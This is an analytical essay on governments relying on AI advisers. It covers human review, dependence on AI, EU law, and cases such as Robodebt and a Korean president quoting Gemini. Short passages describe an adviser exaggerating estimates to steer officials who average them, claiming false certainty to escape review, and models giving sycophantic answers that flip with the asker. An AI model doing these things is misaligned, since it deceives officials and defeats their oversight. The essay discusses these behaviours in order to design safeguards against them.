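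Green proposes moving the main check to an earlier stage. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could adopt the system. This seems right for a system that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, since an agency can test it beforehand. It is harder to apply to an adviser that answers a new question every day. Earlier tests won't have covered a new crisis, so a government would still want somebody to look at the answer.

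The criticism does little to weaken the other two reasons for human approval. A minister who cannot find an error in an epidemic model can still say that the country cares more about schooling than the adviser assumed, and can cancel the adviser's contract.

### Losing skill, then control

Even that power depends on whether the government can manage without the adviser. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) warn in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking* that officials who rely on language models to gather information and draft documents may lose the ability to do this themselves. Their institutions may also come to depend on systems whose terms a supplier can change without notice.

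Lost skill would also weaken the review. An official who has written fifty briefs on schools knows which assumptions usually go wrong, but a successor who has only approved briefs may not. If officials stop 1 of the adviser's 10 errors instead of 5, and still overturn 8 of its 90 right answers, 83 of the final answers will be right.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger version of this problem in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A state depends on citizens to work, pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has reason to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and content. If AI systems do these things better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. A government funded by taxes on largely automated companies could ignore its voters in ways that a government funded by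 taxes on their wages could not.

Competition would drive the change. A company that insists on human approval loses business to one that doesn't, and a country whose army waits for human approval may fear losing a war. The effects could reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence politics, and governments could then stop restraining those companies. People could lose their influence through a long series of decisions that each made sense at the time, and be unable to win it back, without any AI system seizing power or even wanting to.

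This argument is about the future, and nobody has measured the process it describes. It assumes that AI will eventually replace human labour almost everywhere, including in politics. Voters could also act while they still have influence, for instance by reserving some offices for people, and democracies already pay for slow human institutions such as juries. But Kulveit and colleagues identify a kind of dependence on AI that approving decisions one at a time can't prevent. A minister might approve replacing twenty teams of analysts with AI, one after another, because each replacement saves money and works well. Nobody approved the resulting dependence, but after the twentieth replacement the ministry can no longer check the AI's advice or run the schools without it.

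Staying able to reverse course therefore costs money. The ministry needs some people who still do the work themselves, records that another supplier's system can read, and practice in working without its usual AI adviser. It could switch the adviser off for a week each year and see what stops working.

### Making human review more useful

Officials can form their own view before they see the advice. If an official is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the adviser is right on 90, and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 72 questions, both be wrong on 2, and disagree on 26. The disagreements include 8 of the adviser's 10 errors, so the ministry can review those questions closely. If it settles more than 69% of them correctly, it will do better than by always following the adviser. The method works less well if the official and the adviser learned from the same reports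 and make the same mistakes.

Several findings support asking for independent judgements. Berger and colleagues note that using a statistical rule to combine separate human and AI judgements reliably improves on either alone, while letting people adjust the AI's answer does not reliably do so. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the best defences against automation bias make people check the output for themselves.

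People do not easily give up a view they have already formed. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a game in which they made forecasts for a city, received advice and then made a final forecast. When two AI systems advised them, they still gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast.

An adviser can exploit an official's habit of averaging estimates by exaggerating its own. Suppose a city official first estimates that the city needs 100 new classrooms, a second AI system also says 100, and the main adviser thinks the right number is 130. If the adviser answers honestly and the official averages the three numbers, the official will decide to build 110. To get 130 built, the adviser would have to say 190.

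Liu and Sinchaisri derive the best exaggeration mathematically. In their game, a cruder exaggeration that offset the other system's error made people's final forecasts more accurate on average. But an official who receives an exaggerated estimate no longer knows what the adviser believes. A government should therefore score an adviser on the accuracy of its stated estimates, and never on whether officials do what the adviser thinks best.

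Reviewers also need time and the power to reject recommendations. An official who receives 60 recommendations in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is enough to spot a missing zero but not to read a 40-page report. The ministry could send fewer recommendations for review. In-Mind suggests systems that ask for human help when they are unsure and otherwise decide for themselves. That may work for a luggage scanner, but an AI adviser with a hidden aim could avoid review of its worst recommendations by claiming to be sure of them. The ministry itself should choose which recommendations to review, partly by how much harm they could do and partly at random.

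The power to reject a recommendation means little if officials suffer for using it. A ministry could plant known errors among the recommendations, praise officials who catch them, and tell everyone afterwards which ones were wrong. This would also measure how many errors officials catch and how many good recommendations they reject. The ministry needs both numbers to judge whether the veto is worth having.

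Finally, a government can introduce an adviser in stages and measure the effects. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with how users change as they get used to the algorithm. They propose trials in which some people use the tool throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop using it at different times.

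For example, suppose officials make 70% of decisions correctly without an adviser and 75% on the first day with one. After six months, they make 72% correctly with the adviser, but only 64% if the ministry takes it away. An ordinary six-month trial would show a gain of 2 points. It would not show that officials had begun to use the adviser less well and had become 6 points worse at working without it.

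Wang and Baiocchi designed the method for repeated yes-or-no decisions made with a tool that does not change during the trial. The method would suit an adviser on individual school inspections, but not one consulted about a single national closure.

### What the rules require

The most detailed rule on human oversight is *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not specify how many errors overseers should catch, so a system could comply even if its overseers almost never overruled it when they should.

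Article 14 does not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in an annex to the act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Raposo complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only delayed the rules.

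An AI adviser on national policy may fall outside Article 14 even then. The list of high-risk systems, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes those used to decide who gets a school place or a welfare benefit, but not those that give a government general policy advice. Systems that only advise can still be high-risk. The European Commission says this category includes a system that helps a judge apply the law to a case, even though the judge still decides, and a chatbot that a political party uses to persuade voters to support a policy.

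Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that the law authorises. An organisation cannot avoid the rule merely by having a person sign off on the automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But Article 22 covers only decisions about individuals, such as refusing a family's benefit, so it does not apply to a general policy such as closing every school.

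The EU is considering changes to this law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the original proposal would no longer treat such decisions as prohibited outside limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft from the member states dropped the change. The member states settled their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks with the Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing Article 22 still applies.

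Governments have made promises about human control of nuclear weapons, but no court could enforce them. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Neither statement provides for inspections, and it would be hard for one country to check what software another's commanders consult. The American and Chinese statement also covers only the decision itself, so it would allow a president to decide personally after an AI system had chosen which warnings and options to show.

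A declaration on other military uses of AI, also voluntary, asks states to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues say nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024.

In July 2026, Fourie and colleagues published the CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) for using AI in policymaking. They recommended that officials choose the model and its purpose, and remain able to work without it. Officials should check its output against original sources, and a named person should answer for each decision it contributes to. Officials should also look for groups that the model has under-represented, and disclose more about its use the more it contributes to the substance.

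These principles would cover a minister who asks an AI adviser whether to close schools, a case that Article 14 and Article 22 apparently would not cover. But they are a proposal from academics at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, and no government has to follow them. They also leave open how an official with limited time should check a forecast that has no original source to compare it with.

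## What happened when governments relied on automated advice

Experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice from a machine, but only individual cases show what a government does when its critics, its courts or its own lawyers object to that advice. Most of these cases involve simpler software than the AI adviser that optimists hope for, or software used more casually than such an adviser would be.

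### A president asks Gemini

On 21 October 2026, during a dispute over who should attend Cabinet meetings, South Korean president Lee Jae Myung posted an answer from Google's Gemini on the social network X under the heading "I asked Gemini". Earlier that month, a Public Prosecution Office and a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency had replaced the national prosecutors' office. The investigation agency's chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended the Cabinet meeting on 20 October. Opposition politicians objected that the chief should keep a distance from the president and government officials because the agency might one day have to investigate them.

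Lee was breaking with a long-standing convention. The newspaper Chosun Ilbo, as relayed by 凤凰网, reported that no prosecutor general had attended a Cabinet meeting in the 25 years from 2000. At the end of 2025, Lee told the agencies under ministries to start attending Cabinet meetings.

Gemini's answer cited Article 66 of the constitution and Article 11 of the Government Organization Act, and explained that the president directs the heads of all central administrative agencies. It then went well beyond the law, calling the demand to keep the chiefs out of cabinet meetings sophistry and a dangerous idea that would put investigators beyond democratic control, as 김 (2026) reported in *李대통령 “제미나이에 물어봤다... 중수청장 국무회의 참석 배제 주장은 위헌적 궤변”*.

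Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves, as Yi (2026) recounts in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*. Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and Gemini answered that it could. Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had described regular attendance as inappropriate. Na Kyung-won accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The main opposition party's leader asked about Lee's criminal trials, which have been on hold since he took office. He said Gemini had answered that of course they should resume.

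Most of these answers about the Cabinet do not contradict each other. The law determines whether a president may invite an investigator to the Cabinet, but whether doing so is wise depends on how the gain in government coordination compares with the loss of public confidence in the investigators. The answer that Lee posted treated the law as if it settled both questions. A civic group that usually sides with the ruling party commented that a legal power to supervise the agencies does not justify having their chiefs attend Cabinet meetings. Lim (2026), in the Korea Herald column *Stop saying these things about AI*, described constitutional interpretation and political prudence as "braided together" in the dispute.

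The president's office replied that Lee had "only checked facts on laws with the AI". That fairly describes the two articles, which anyone can look up, but not the words "sophistry" and "dangerous idea". Lee did not need Gemini for the legal argument, since he had cited the same act himself at a Cabinet meeting on 13 October (문, 2026, *李 "수사·공소 기관장 국무회의 참석은 헌법상 당연"*). He later said he had quoted Gemini to show that his critics contradicted basic logic and facts, not because he lacked the answer.

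Lee had made the decision months before, so Gemini probably had no influence on it. He used its answer as support from an apparently neutral outsider, and his opponents found they could get the same kind of support just as easily. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, so each side's questions may have produced the answers it wanted. Lee had some reason to be careful, since he had told Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in April that Gemini occasionally gives answers that miss the question.

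The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson answered a Korean journalist's questions about the case and published her full replies as *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (Bryson, 2026). Bryson thinks people should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. Chatbots make this harder because the sources they list may not be the ones their answers came from. Readers can still check whether those sources support the answer, but this takes time. When an answer is hard to get, Bryson asks several independent models, preferably from different countries. She sees no simple way to monitor whether a leader uses AI well, and puts more trust in surrounding powerful people with others who can hold them to account.

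By this standard, Lee did one thing right by naming the system and showing its answer, which let his opponents test it within days. When reporters asked President Trump how he uses AI, he replied, "I don't want to tell you that" (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Bryson's advice to ask several models might not have helped Lee much, because models may well agree when given the same leading question. Asking one model for the best case against his position would have been a better test.

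The practice continued after the row, but on 27 October Lee told the chiefs that attendance was not compulsory and that about once a month would do. Kim attended again a week later, according to 이 (2026) in *李대통령이 “한 달 한 번쯤 오시라” 했는데... 김지용 중수청장, 또 국무회의 참석*.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The software applied one simple rule and did not use modern AI. The rule was wrong, and anyone could have found the error by checking the calculation by hand.

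Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for the whole year. The software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits, earning nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

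| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the software | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | A$600 |
| Correct benefit | none claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due according to the software | none claimed | A$200 |

The person reported every dollar truthfully and received the right amount, but the software calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the last 13 fortnights, for a total debt of A$5,200. The annual total of A$26,000 is correct either way, so rechecking the tax records would not reveal the mistake. Averaging works only for people whose earnings hardly vary. Peter Whiteford, who analysed it for the royal commission into the scheme, pointed out in The Conversation that it suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

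According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department invited people to show that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they failed to. The department did not have to prove that the money was owed. The scheme covered benefits going back to 2010–11, so some people needed payslips more than five years old.

Under Robodebt, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each, The New Daily (2023) reported. The royal commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Compensation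 is still being settled, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

### Warnings that did not reach the people deciding

The government had good legal advice before the scheme began. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that calculating benefits from averaged income might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it. By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning the accuracy and legality of the debts. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the scheme continued.

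Outside oversight also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that one official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled that investigation, and that another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, the responsible minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The government did not stop raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that parts of the process broke the law.

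Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, wrote in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that she had expected to find out how "such a patently unreliable methodology" came into use. She was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public interest.

A current language model would probably spot the averaging error, but that might not have prevented the harm, because some officials already knew about the legal problem. The Cabinet committee needed to see advice that already existed. This supports the part of Shulman's argument for AI advisers that concerns publicity, because ministers who had seen the 2014 advice would have found it much harder to defend approving the scheme. It does not support the idea that governments mainly lack intelligence. An AI adviser's answers might have been ignored in the same way if only the sponsoring department could read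 them.

Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) follow this logic. The commission recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law. It also recommended that departments that automate decisions explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It asked the government to consider a body with the power to audit automated decisions. Publishing the rule would have been especially effective for Robodebt, since the example above is enough to see what is wrong with the rule. Publishing a large language model's weights would help less, because a reader can't see from billions of numbers why the model recommended something.

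The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a similar failure, though the software was more sophisticated and a person reviewed its results. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score benefit applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. An official then reviewed the high-risk applications without knowing why the model had picked them. The authority could also demand a whole year's benefit back over a small paperwork mistake. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many for sums they could not pay, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

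The Australian software got people's income wrong. The Dutch model affected whom officials investigated, and a harsh reading of the law then caused much of the harm. In both countries, people had to disprove the suspicion against them, and individual complaints took years to change the policy. But both systems dealt with one person at a time, so they are better evidence about how governments treat warnings than about whether an AI system could recommend a good tax policy or pandemic plan.

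### Ministers and officials who consult chatbots

Today's politicians use language models more loosely, and much of that use leaves no public record. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in automated systems, investigated this in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026). Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots, particularly Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the model his unsorted ideas, asks for structure and two or three additions, thinks about the result and repeats this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his capacity as minister.

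Both statements could be true if the ministry counts those hours as private. But a digital minister's thoughts about digital policy do not seem private in any useful sense. If they count as private, the public cannot check the model's suggestions, and the disclosure rules do not cover the uses most likely to affect policy.

After a request from the magazine New Scientist, the British government disclosed seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had put to ChatGPT, including why small businesses are slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. It then rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious". Irish government departments say their staff may use some AI tools but must not use them to generate answers to questions from parliament or the media, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026).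 In the United States, Senator Tommy Tuberville has said he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about issues such as public health insurance.

Because real prompts are hard to get, AlgorithmWatch wrote its own, in the style that government guidance recommends. In one test, a policy analyst asked a model to answer two emails about regulating AI. One came from the office of a centre-left politician who favoured strong rules, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right politician and now chancellor, who worried about the burden on companies. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's answer to the first was that the evidence favoured strong regulation, and its answer to the second was that the evidence favoured caution, each with "medium confidence".

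Marsh attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails also contained opposite worries, and the prompt asked the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. An official who wants an honest assessment should therefore leave out both the minister's name and opinion, although some guidance suggests including them.

A second test changed only the source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a Swiss university institute, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to a foundation that campaigns against nuclear power. The model found it implausible that the foundation would make such an argument, which is a reason to doubt the attribution but doesn't make the argument weaker. People often conclude the opposite, that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent. Marsh describes these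 tests as small and says that similar changes often had no effect, so the tests show that such effects can occur but not how common they are.

### Invented references and an AI "minister"

Some official reports have contained material that a language model probably made up. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its roughly A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government on software that penalises jobseekers. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included a made-up quotation from a judgment about Robodebt. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. In the same year, the White House published a report on children's health that cited nonexistent studies. Officials blamed formatting problems, although some references contained traces of ChatGPT.

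Anyone can check in minutes whether a reference exists, so these mistakes are better evidence of the publishers' failure to check than of the limits of AI. Deloitte's client said that the recommendations did not change after the corrections. If so, the recommendations did not depend on the faulty references, and readers still do not know what they were based on. Checking whether a real study supports the sentence that cites it takes much longer, and a report can cite studies that don't support its claims even when every reference is accurate.

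In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public procurement free of corruption. The virtual assistant already helped citizens use government services online. Rama remained legally responsible for the system despite its government title. By April 2026, according to Marsh, an Albanian actress was suing over the use of her likeness.

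The appointment alone is not evidence that Diella reduces corruption. To judge whether it does, outsiders would need to see the bids, the scores and the reasons for each award, and compare them with those for similar contracts that people awarded. They would also need to know who writes the requirements, because if an official drafts a tender that only one company can meet, even an incorruptible scoring system will give that company the contract.

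### Benefits, and the policies people make without AI

The best-documented benefits of AI in government are in routine work. In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built on language models, and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the business department found no evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive. Consult, a British tool, sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and its results were close to those of human officials. Marsh lists further uses, such as detecting plastic in water and digitising old maps. These examples don't show that AI has led a government to choose better policies.

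Popularity is weak evidence of benefit too. In the summer of 2025, the British government's own chatbot, Redbox, had more than 6,000 users who sent 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was closing it, partly because Microsoft had made a similar product free to many departments.

In *How AI can transform policymaking* (2026), Laura Gilbert, who used to lead data science at 10 Downing Street, argues that governments should use AI more. Much of the argument rests on how badly people make policy now. More than once, Gilbert watched "four blokes from the same school" settle a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, to be announced in the morning.

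Her main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies, which it paid partly by results. But data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute them to a particular company, so the ministry was paying for something it could not properly measure. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who did committed 22% more offences each. Ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467 million.

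An AI adviser asked to find weaknesses in the plan could easily have raised the problem of measurement. Probation staff could have raised it too, and they did object at the time, but the ministry went ahead without a pilot. As with Robodebt, what matters is whether advice from an AI system would have been harder to ignore. It might have been if parliament had been able to read it before the contracts were signed. Advice given privately to an official would probably have made no difference.

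### How much the cases can show

Reporters write about failures much more often than about briefings that turned out fine. Suppose officials use AI for 10,000 briefings and 100 contain a serious error. If the press reports half of the bad briefings and one in a thousand of the sound ones, the public will hear of about 50 failures and 10 successes. Five out of six reported cases will be failures, although 99% of the briefings were sound. Press coverage can also understate failures, because reporters can't see from a briefing that it leaves out the best option, and because some harms take years to emerge, as with Robodebt, which would have looked like a modest success in early 2016.

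It is also rarely clear what a government would have done without the software. South Korea is an exception, because Lee had adopted the policy and the legal argument before he posted Gemini's answer. Gilbert's probation case shows that people can make expensive mistakes without software, but she picked it because it went badly, so it can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a government took a machine's advice. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced tariffs that followed a simple formula, which divides the American trade deficit with a country by American imports from it and halves the result. If Americans buy $10 billion of goods from a country and sell it $4 billion, the tariff is 30%. Several chatbots gave much the same formula when people asked how to eliminate trade deficits, while warning that it was crude and risky. Marsh thinks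 the administration may have got the formula from a chatbot but admits this can't be proved. An official in a hurry could also have come up with such a simple formula without a chatbot.

Governments could produce better evidence by recording which briefings used AI and letting auditors examine a random sample of them, along with some that people wrote unaided. The auditors would see routine successes as well as failures. They could also compare the error rates of the two groups, but the comparison would be fair only if officials had chosen at random which briefings could use AI.
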